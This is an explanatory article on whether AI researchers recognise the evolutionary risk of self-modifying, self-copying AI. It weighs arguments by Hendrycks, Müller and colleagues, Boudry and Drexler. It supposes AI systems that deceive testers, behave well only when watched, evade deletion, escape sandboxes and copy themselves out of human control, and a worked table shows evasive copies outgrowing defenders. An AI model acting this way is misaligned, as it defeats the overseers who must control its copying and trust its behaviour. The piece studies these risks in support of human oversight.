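# Do AI researchers recognise the evolutionary risks of self-modifying AI?

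## What does it mean to say that researchers do not recognise this risk?

Evolutionary risk is the danger that selection favours AI systems that spread or persist against human interests, whether or not anyone intended it. A small group of biologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers argue that once AI systems can copy and change themselves, natural selection may start to act on them as it does on bacteria and weeds. Several add that the possibility gets too little attention in the wider debate on AI. Whether this complaint is fair to AI researchers depends on what counts as recognising a risk, who counts as an AI researcher, and what kind of system the argument concerns.

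### Systems that change themselves

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own code, instructions, memory, tools or weights, while it works or between versions. Most current examples are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running code and using other software. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Ordinary software around the model supplies written instructions, stores notes and gives access to tools.

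Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to alter. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a fixed base prompt and a separate store of "prompt notes" that hold further instructions on how to behave. The agent can ask to add, rewrite or delete these notes based on how its earlier work went, but its weights do not change. The software applies each edit between turns, records what led to it and keeps the old versions so that the edit can be undone.

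Memory works in a similar way, except that one agent can pass on what it learns to others. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that handles customers' requests searches a shared memory before it completes a task, and it can save a lesson for agents that meet similar requests later. Those agents may then act differently, even though the underlying model never changes.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case for code, a system built out of coding agents. An agent reads the logs of its performance on a programming test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own program, which produces a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the software selects the parents of later agents. The language model that powers all the agents stays frozen.

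Weights are the hardest layer to change by hand, because no one can tell what a given number does by looking at it. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and blocked the usual methods of training. The model examined its failures on practice problems and wrote new values directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. This is an early result from a preprint. In five of the first eight sessions of that kind, the model withdrew and left its weights unchanged, and smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

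Machine-learning researchers often describe such systems as "self-evolving", which can be confusing. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) use the term for an agent that changes its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to do better in future. They add that doing this fully autonomously is still an aspiration. Their formal definition is a function that takes an agent system, a record of what it did and the feedback it received, and returns a modified agent system. This definition includes no population and no copying. An agent that revises its notes every evening adapts, but selection cannot act on it if it is the only one of its kind.

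### What makes it evolution

Evolution by natural selection happens in any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits. The usual statement of the conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes two versions, and the later one, from 1978, runs roughly as follows:

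1. Individuals differ from one another in physiology, form and behaviour (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents more, on average, than they resemble other individuals (heredity).
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, at once or in later generations (differential reproduction).

Lewontin's 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, while the later text requires only that traits be heritable. The later wording is easier to apply to software, since anyone with access can check whether a copy keeps its parent's prompt or code, while the copy's success takes longer to measure. Philosophers have described populations that meet the conditions in either version but do not change, for instance because selection holds several variants in balance. The words "because of those traits" exclude differences in success that are due to luck. If one agent has more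 copies than another only because its owner happened to have spare servers, the next generation need not be any different as a result.

None of the conditions involves genes or living tissue. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three. Its agents differ, each new agent starts from its parent's code, and the software picks parents roughly in proportion to their test scores, but lowers the odds for those that already have many offspring. The single agent with its prompt notes does not meet the conditions. Shared memory is harder to classify, because agents pass lessons to one another but leave no offspring.

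Meeting the conditions does not make a system dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry points out that human designers chose the tests on which the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents succeed or fail. Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, is the main critic of a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, which gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control which systems are copied, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on the open environment, and no human controls the copying. Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and how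 safe the breeder scenario is.

### Speed and copying

People who discuss self-modifying AI often confuse its evolutionary risk with an older worry, the intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still. If this process speeds up and sustains itself without human work, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea that *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* traces back to the mathematician I. J. Good. The same article reports that most self-improvement loops so far level off quickly, so recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion. The worry about an explosion is that capability might grow faster than people can respond, whereas the evolutionary risk depends on which systems get copied and could arise even among systems that are not improving.

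The Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary theory, shows the difference. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it as the starting point for a model of AI systems that design their own successors. For any measurable trait z in a population,

change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + average of (z′ − z)

where f is the number of offspring a system leaves, F is the population's average of f, and z′ is the average trait among a system's offspring. The second average counts each parent in proportion to its offspring. The covariance term captures selection: it is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term captures how far offspring differ from their parents.

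Suppose half the systems in a population resist being shut down (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0), and the resistant design leaves three exact copies of itself for every one the other leaves. After one generation, the resistant share has risen from a half to three quarters. This change comes entirely from the covariance term, and no system has become cleverer. Now suppose instead that z is programming skill, and that every system designs exactly one successor, which scores ten points higher than its parent. The average rises by ten points and the covariance is zero, so this is self-improvement without selection. In practice selection and self-improvement could happen together, and Harris models that case. He finds that even fitness (reproductive success) need not rise over time without further assumptions, which is a reason not to treat "evolution" as a synonym for progress.

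Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want safety assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as the familiar "How capable is this model?" A researcher may have thought hard about one of these questions and never about the other, so their survey answer about superhuman AI or an intelligence explosion is little evidence of whether they recognise evolutionary risk.

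### The claim and its wording

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made their claim in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, calls the possibility of evolvable AI "underappreciated in debates on AI safety and existential risk". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason for the neglect: much of the discussion centres on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, but an organism can do harm without superior intelligence, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals.

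Boudry disputes much of their paper but accepts this part of it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for Quillette, he writes that "surprisingly little attention is paid to evolution by natural selection" in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. Most commentators, he says, rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and gain resources. (A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone has switched it off.)

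Agreement between two opposing sides deserves some weight, but both are describing a debate, and neither counted researchers. A few dozen writers can set the topics of a debate. Thousands of researchers may know an argument without writing about it, and most may have missed one that is widely discussed. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conceded that experts have reached "no consensus" about how grave a threat AI poses to humanity, or about the dangers peculiar to evolvable AI. To support urgent regulation, they cited the converging "intuition" of their own team and of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. The views of these four people may be well founded, but they don't show what the field thinks.

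### Four grades of recognition

Saying that a researcher recognises this risk could mean at least four things: that she has come across the argument, that she finds it plausible, that she ranks evolution among the main risks from AI, or that she acts on it by changing what she studies, builds or releases.

A researcher who develops coding agents might have read most of Hendrycks's paper and found its argument plausible. She might expect that if agents could copy themselves across the internet with nobody in charge, the persistent ones would multiply. But she thinks people will keep control of the copying, so evolution is not among the five AI dangers that worry her most, which are cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. She would count as recognising the risk in a survey of which dangers researchers have heard of, but not in a survey of their main concerns.

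Her conduct may not settle the matter either. Suppose she runs her agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and logs every version. Those precautions would help prevent uncontrolled copying, but she may have taken them because her department requires them. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox under human oversight, but we cannot tell from this alone whether they had evolutionary risk in mind or the ordinary hazards of running machine-written code.

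People also do not always move through the grades in order. Boudry clearly knows the argument and accepts it for systems that reproduce without human supervision. He ranks the risk much lower than its proponents do, and doubts that current AI is close to that point or that such systems would end the world. Yet in *What Does AI Want?* he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

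Some prominent AI researchers have encountered the argument. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, opens with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that natural selection will favour systems which put their own survival first if people do not program advanced AI correctly. This one remark does not show where he would rank the danger or how many of his colleagues agree with him. No known survey includes a direct question to AI researchers about evolutionary risk, so the evidence on all four grades has to come from related questions.

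To say that researchers *underestimate* the risk is a stronger claim still, because it requires the risk to be larger than they think, which no survey of opinion can establish. A typical researcher who put the chance of an evolutionary catastrophe this century at one in a thousand would be underestimating it if the true figure were one in twenty and overestimating it if the true figure were one in a million. She might have given the subject equally little thought in either case. "Underappreciated" falls between the two claims, since it implies that attention is low and ought to be higher. Müller and his co-authors base the second part largely on the stakes, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Someone could accept that argument without knowing whether researchers' estimates are too low.

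### Who counts as an AI researcher

Studies of what "AI researchers" believe sample different groups. Some survey people who have published at large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS. Others contact people who have posted AI papers on arXiv, a server for work that has mostly not yet been peer reviewed. Others poll members of a learned society, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A few cover staff at frontier labs, usually through interviews. These are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

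These groups overlap, but they probably differ in ways relevant to evolutionary risk. Conference authors include many doctoral students and specialists who may never have worked on an agent. A sample from arXiv also includes physicists and doctors who apply machine learning to their own subjects. A learned society's members may include people from older branches of AI, such as evolutionary computation, which has used variation and selection to produce programs since the 1960s. Those members almost certainly know that software can evolve, though they know evolution mainly as a tool. Frontier lab staff see the newest systems first and decide how companies release them, but they are few, they work under confidentiality and many have a financial stake in the outcome.

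The choice of whom to count as a researcher can reverse the answer. If seven in ten lab employees had met the evolutionary argument but only two in ten conference authors had, "most AI researchers know it" would be true only of the lab employees. A few hundred people at the labs may matter more than many thousands elsewhere when the question is whether researchers act on the risk, because people at the labs can limit copying. The larger group matters more when the question is what the field believes.

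Many who write about evolutionary risk would be marginal to any of these samples. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, Boudry is a philosopher, Harris works at an institute of neurology, and Rana and Singh work at India's medical research council. Steels and Hendrycks are the clearest exceptions. Boudry thinks it is a mistake to leave the matter to machine-learning specialists alone, because judging whether a system could have interests of its own also requires what biologists and psychologists know about goals. He expects specialists without that knowledge to fear AI too much because they read human drives into software. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want evolutionary knowledge in the debate, but they expect it to make people more afraid.

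## Why would self-modifying systems carry an evolutionary risk?

Most of the case for evolutionary risk comes from two papers. Hendrycks made the argument in general terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave it a more biological form in PNAS three years later. A researcher would have to know this reasoning, and find it at least plausible, to count as recognising the risk. Neither paper reports data on what AI researchers believe. Hendrycks remarks that some of them may think AI would behave selfishly only if someone designed it to, but he gives no figures. He also notes that he wrote the paper for a wide audience, though he usually writes for researchers.

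### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions and expects AI systems to meet them easily. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agent. Developers base new versions on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse architectures and data that worked before. Hendrycks calls this form of heredity "retention", and it requires only that a new version resemble the one before it, without anything having to reproduce. Some designs will spread further than others because people copy what succeeds. His example is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and insecure, and Microsoft turned to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

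Browsers have evolved in this sense for decades while remaining under human control. For Hendrycks, the open question is how strong selection will be among AI systems. He expects it to be strong if the systems change quickly, if there are many varieties, and if firms or states compete hard.

Competition gives people reasons to stop supervising AI. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, a company's AI has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year. The managers find that vague instructions save time, so they stop writing briefs, and later they let the system spend money and hire staff. Firms that refuse to do the same lose business. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to war, where commanders may accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they are certain to lose without them.

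His historical evidence is the change from programs such as Deep Blue to deep learning. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules its engineers could inspect, while deep learning systems learn for themselves and their workings are mostly unreadable. Developers gave up transparency for performance and could do so again. But this history doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish than Deep Blue was.

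Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a person's job often is too. He gives several reasons why selection would favour such behaviour. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. If two agents are equally useful but one is more embedded in a company's daily operations, the company will be slower to switch that one off.

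Natural selection also produces cooperation, as in vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations and argues that they would not protect people from highly capable AI. Animals may return favours, but this pays only while the other side has something to offer. They may help relatives, which selection favours when

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. Between an AI and a human, r is roughly zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough to satisfy the inequality. Between two copies of the same AI it is close to one, so AI systems might help each other and neglect us. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but once humans contribute nothing, a group made up only of AIs would beat a mixed one. Finally, a very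 intelligent AI might work out that it ought to treat people well. Hendrycks thinks this is possible, but it requires that moral truths exist and that reason can find them, that they turn out to be good for humans, and that the AI acts on them.

This would not be catastrophic if people could reliably spot selfish systems and shut them down, but Hendrycks doubts they could do so with AI more capable than themselves. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so, other things being equal, such a system could do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking in one second. It might also behave well only when tested, like the Volkswagen cars whose software lowered emissions during official tests. Testers would then remove the systems that misbehave openly and leave those that hide it, so concealment would become more common.

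Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish agents would outcompete them. In many older accounts of AI risk, one powerful system acquires a faulty goal in training and pursues it to the extreme, for instance by turning everything it can reach into paperclips. Hendrycks thinks a system fixated on such a goal would fare badly among rivals that were not. He expects people to lose influence gradually until they are a second-class species. He proposes "fitness convergence" in place of instrumental convergence. If AI systems can edit their own values, he argues, those that come to value their own spread above everything else will displace the rest.

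The step from strong selection to selfishness is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on who does the selecting. Hendrycks allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that humans might always decide which AIs are fittest, but he considers both unlikely by default. Boudry and Friederich disagree, arguing that people are domesticating AI and choosing docile systems.

### Breeders and ecosystems

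Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument centres on who does the selecting. Breeder scenarios are already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of their paper, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve the instructions given to a language model through repeated rounds of variation and selection. In AutoML-Zero, researchers rediscovered some of the core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. People have also bred "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In each case, someone chose the measure of success and could discard the variants that scored badly.

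In an ecosystem scenario, systems that keep running, obtain computing power or avoid deletion leave more copies without anyone selecting them. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* states that selfish replication in open environments "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Part of the evidence comes from simulations such as Tierra, in which parasites evolved in a population of self-copying programs.

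An AI would not need to be hostile to cause harm on a large scale. The paper's example is cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis filled the ancient atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. The announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert something we need to survive. This prediction assumes that nothing else stops the AI's growth first, but rivals or shortages limit the growth of most organisms long before those organisms threaten everyone else.

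Many real cases would fall between the two scenarios. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model it has trained to be helpful and docile. A social media firm adapts the model and keeps whichever version holds users' attention longest. A fraudster keeps the version that best evades spam filters. Each is a breeder, but nobody controls the population as a whole, and the later choices may undo the company's training. Boudry quotes Müller and his co-authors, who write that such a system "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", but he replies that many breeders with different aims are still breeders.

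The three authors consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply that even a single breeder in charge would have to rely on "phenotypic" evaluation of complex systems. The breeder sees how a system behaves in tests but cannot check how it would behave in every other situation, so rare disasters are hard to find. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have about a 99% chance of missing the failure. A system that deceives people might also gain leverage over them and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. The breeder scenario would then have become an ecosystem scenario without anyone deciding to change it.

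### How AI could evolve faster than organisms

Self-modification matters to the argument because it could supply variation without human help. An agent that rewrites its own notes or code produces new variants as it works, and its copies can inherit the changes.

An agent's copies can inherit whatever it has learned, provided that the lesson is stored in something that gets copied, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at the forge. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms passed them on. AI developers already use several methods that would make this possible. One person can train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the rest of it, and others can attach it to their own copies. Developers can also merge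 two or more models by combining their weights, and the merged model may inherit some of what each had learned.

Changes that a system makes to itself enter the Price equation through the second term, the average difference between parents and offspring. In most organisms, mutations are random with respect to what would be useful, so selection can only spread the rare helpful ones that arise among many neutral or harmful ones. A system that revises itself in light of experience can leave offspring that are already better adapted than it was, and selection then spreads the best of those.

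AI systems could also gain abilities by borrowing existing code. Bacteria sometimes pick up a resistance gene from another lineage, which is much quicker than evolving one, and cancers can exploit developmental programs that the body already carries. Müller and his co-authors expect evolving AI to do something similar with software, according to The Brighter Side of News. A language model has access to a huge stock of public code and can reason about which pieces would help it to survive or spread, so a variant might gain a complicated new ability in one step.

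These mechanisms affect the speed of evolution but don't determine what evolves. A developer could use an adapter to distribute a safety fix just as quickly, if the people running the copies chose to install it. But rapid evolution would leave less time to notice a dangerous variant before it became common, and Steels calls the speed "deeply alarming" in the HUN-REN announcement.

The authors suggest that the result might be a major transition in evolution, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. It means a reorganisation of life at a deeper level, with new ways of storing and passing on information. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years. The authors make this claim more cautiously than their others. They acknowledge that people still maintain the machines on which AI runs, and that developers'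 rules on deployment still limit open-ended evolution. Their April paper also stated that no known agent could fully replicate itself. By July, they were citing two experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, though they accepted that this ability had not evolved.

### Intelligence and control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is riskier than animal breeding, which farmers have done for thousands of years without losing control of their animals. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which has no bearing on whether a cow can control her own breeding. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because theirs is superior.

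Livestock breeders often change traits they were not selecting for, because those traits are linked to the ones they were. Suppose that a lab tests a thousand coding agents and develops only the best hundred. An agent that programs well tends to be good at finding flaws in software, including the software meant to contain it. The lab has selected only for test scores, yet the next generation will probably be better at getting out of a sandbox. The HUN-REN announcement claims that selection for intelligence will raise both the ability of AI systems to deceive people and escape control and the probability that they do so. The livestock comparison supports the claim about ability much better than the claim about probability, because a system that is better at escaping is not necessarily more inclined to escape.

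The authors also think that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. A simple system could exploit human weaknesses such as an appetite for sugar or a desire for affection, and current chatbots already appeal to the desire for affection. Users of a companion program, for example, might become so attached to it that they pay to keep it running and recommend it to their friends. If the versions that inspire the most attachment leave the most copies, the program could become steadily better at keeping people attached without any plan to do so.

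Müller and his co-authors give the rabies virus as an example of manipulation without intelligence. The virus shows that such manipulation is possible, but it evolved among mammals over a very long time, and the example leaves open how soon AI could evolve the same ability. They think the milestone to watch is the point at which AI systems become complex enough to evolve greater complexity, and they call human-level AI an "arbitrary threshold". If they are right, a researcher who expects human-level AI to take another 40 years can't conclude from that alone that she can ignore existential risk until then, because evolutionary risk could begin earlier.

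### Does imperfect control defeat itself?

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and spare resistant ones, so heavy use makes resistance more common. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts to control evolving AI to have a similar effect. Unless the control is 100% effective, they argue, it will select more strongly for the ability to evade it than for any other ability.

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that software spreading across the internet starts with 1,000,000 ordinary copies and 10 copies of a variant that is better at hiding. In each generation, every copy is replaced by two new ones, and defenders then find and delete 60% of the ordinary copies but only 40% of the evasive ones. The number of ordinary copies is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per generation, so it shrinks, while the number of evasive copies is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 =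 1.2, so it grows.

| Generation | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 10 | 107,374 | 62 | 107,436 |
| 20 | 11,529 | 383 | 11,912 |
| 28 | 1,934 | 1,648 | 3,582 |
| 29 | 1,547 | 1,978 | 3,525 |
| 30 | 1,238 | 2,374 | 3,612 |
| 40 | 133 | 14,698 | 14,831 |

The evasive kind becomes the majority in generation 29, when the total is at its lowest, more than 99% below where it began. Defenders who counted only the total would think they were succeeding for 29 generations, and then the total would start to rise. By generation 64 there would be over a million copies again, nearly all of them evasive.

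If the defenders instead delete 55% of the evasive copies, the number of those copies changes by a factor of 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 per generation. The original 10 would dwindle to fewer than one, on average, after 22 generations, and the ordinary copies would be gone after about 62. Selection still favours evasion, because the evasive copies decline more slowly than the ordinary ones, even though both kinds die out.

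Müller and his co-authors are therefore right that imperfect control selects for evasion. It doesn't follow that control has to be perfect. It has to hold every variant below replacement, the level at which each copy leaves one surviving copy on average. If each copy makes R new ones per generation, and the defenders delete a share d of them, the population shrinks when

R × (1 − d) < 1, or equivalently d > 1 − 1/R

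With two new copies per generation, the defenders must delete more than half of them. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent, since health workers eradicated it without vaccinating everyone on Earth. But software can copy itself much faster than a virus can pass between people. With ten copies per generation, the defenders must delete more than 90%, and with a thousand, more than 99.9%. So for software that copies itself very quickly, the authors may be nearly right in practice that control must be complete.

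The defenders must also limit the number of new evasive variants that arise. Suppose there are no evasive copies at the start, but one new copy in a million is evasive by chance. If the defenders delete 60% of ordinary copies, the ordinary copies will make about ten million more before they disappear, and around ten of those will be evasive. If the defenders delete 90%, the ordinary copies will make only 2.5 million more, of which two or three will be evasive. Faster removal is safer because it gives the population fewer chances to produce evasive copies.

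The calculation assumes that the defenders never learn. Real defenders could study the evasive copies and improve their methods. If they noticed the problem in generation 29 and began deleting 60% of the evasive kind as well, they would face about 2,000 copies rather than a million, and both kinds would decline. To do this, they would need to track each kind separately.

### What the authors propose

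Above all, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to keep the reproduction of AI under human control. The HUN-REN announcement says this control should be centralised, "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News, a person would have to approve any attempt by an AI system to deploy itself or set itself up on a new machine.

Their other proposals target heredity and selection. They want to treat adapters, merges and other model variants as genetic material, by recording where each one came from and reviewing it before others build on it. They also want routine tests for deception, so that deceptive systems lose out instead of spreading. Their full list includes licences for developers, staged releases, outside audits and ways for people to override a system. Evolution by natural selection requires copying, heredity and differences in success, so reliably removing any one of them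 would prevent it. They recommend working on all three, presumably because no single measure is reliable.

Hendrycks puts more weight on the competition that drives selection. He urges companies and states to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to reduce it, and calls for more safety research. He would also withhold legal rights from AI systems for several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems continue. He also suggests helping cooperative AIs band together to restrain selfish ones. He admits that such a coalition might turn against humans and that every safeguard he discusses has flaws, so he would use many at once.

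In a letter responding to the PNAS paper, Rana and Singh complain that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They would have assessors examine five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging
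- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, popularity or success at avoiding detection
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or the like

The rules would require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's lineage, and would bar them from releasing any system that could rent computing power by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. The rules would be easiest to enforce when a company runs the model on its own servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter them without permission, and remove the signature.

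## Is a researcher who doubts the risk making a mistake?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that we shouldn't expect AI to seek power, because humans got their drive for dominance from natural selection and AI would not be a product of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich cite this argument in *The Selfish Machine* but don't rely on it, because natural selection can act on software as well as on organisms. They still doubt that AI will become selfish, since they expect people to control which systems survive.

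These two positions might look the same in a survey. No one has counted how many AI researchers hold either of them, so the arguments can't show what the field believes, only whether a doubter has overlooked something.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He compares populations by, for example, how accurately their members copy themselves, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Most animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are marginal because they have no source of mutations. Some viruses spread more than others, but nothing new arises for selection to act on.

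AI development also differs from animal evolution in ways that Boudry and Friederich consider important. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, whereas a lab can copy a technique from any rival that publishes it. Once every lab has the same improvement, it no longer gives one lineage an advantage over another. Labs can also replace a whole design at once, while animals mostly change in small steps. People also guide AI development by proposing changes with some idea of their effects and by choosing which results to keep. Choosing the results matters more, because breeders can get the traits they want even from random variation.

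Weak inheritance is another reason to doubt the risk. According to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, companies compete and sometimes start other companies, but much of a company's character comes from its executives, and a new company cannot copy them. If each generation keeps half of what set its parent apart, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so selection cannot build on changes from many generations earlier. This doubt has some force for models that a lab trains from scratch with new data and methods, but almost none for prompts, code and adapters, which people and programs can copy exactly over any number of generations.

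### The domestication argument

Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike because, he says, the difference has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that his conclusion depends on that difference. To show that AI will evolve, he uses a definition of evolution broad enough to include a farmer choosing which bulls to breed. He then predicts selfish AI, but the evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes from organisms whose breeding nobody directs.

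Dogs are their main counterexample. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. But owners often kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from breeding, and this selection has made many breeds meek and obedient.

On this view, a population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, as they still do with AI. GPT-5 did not arise because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself and competed with other models in the wild. If testers find that a model deceives people or seeks power, its developers have reason to remove those traits or abandon the model. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a system that didn't do what people want would "soon die out".

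They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The argument gives us reason to expect AI that suits whoever selects it. That should reassure everyone else only if the selectors want something harmless.

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, and argue that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. House cats are hard to classify, for example, because most choose their own mates. Domestication can also end. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes how domesticated organisms have established themselves outside human care, even though domestication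 can leave them less able to thrive there. So, as Boudry and Friederich accept, people's current control over AI's reproduction doesn't guarantee that they will keep it.

One reader of Boudry's essay found some comfort in feral dogs, which keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI might likewise stay docile for a while. How long it stayed docile would depend on how quickly its descendants changed, and software can change much faster than dogs.

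### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks expects competition to push developers into choosing dangerous systems. *The Selfish Machine* argues against this using the history of aviation and nuclear power. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines compete on safety, and regulators add their own rules. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Some critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards, but it became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced.

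AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in ways nobody has listed. Its workings are also largely opaque. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both problems, but they see no reason why either should favour selfish systems.

The history of aviation is less reassuring if the first serious AI accident could be irreversible. Airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes, and the industry survived to correct the faults. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, provided that these happen before an irreversible one.

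Müller and his co-authors argue that breeders who judge AI only by its behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but replies that until recently all breeders worked that way, knowing nothing about the underlying genetics. He and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active, the kind of fault that Müller and his co-authors fear. But a farmer can dig up a bad crop, while developers could withdraw a bad AI system only if they still controlled all its copies.

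### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, raises a different objection in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), about what selection acts on when people develop AI. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or don't. In machine learning, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts a model's parameters so that the model makes fewer errors on its training tasks. Developers choose architectures, data and training methods by similar standards. The model's own survival is not part of the score, and even a poor intermediate version is useful, because the procedure uses its errors to adjust the next one.

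It is also hard to say what the unit of survival would be. A single AI product may use dozens of models for one task and drop them afterwards. Many copies of a system can pool their experience and all receive the same update, so knowledge persists even if no individual copy does. Drexler concludes that even a highly capable AI will by default respond to requests without having drives of its own. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave like an organism, since it is a product of engineering rather than evolution.

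Drexler still sees dangers in AI. Language models learn from human writing, so they can imitate people who want to survive or gain power. He also lists reinforcement learning and economic pressure among the possible sources of self-preserving behaviour. His main worry is that AI will evolve towards pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement and independence, much as social media algorithms that maximise engagement have produced addiction and polarisation. This resembles the companion program that spreads because users become attached to it. A researcher could therefore agree with Drexler's whole essay and still recognise one form of evolutionary risk.

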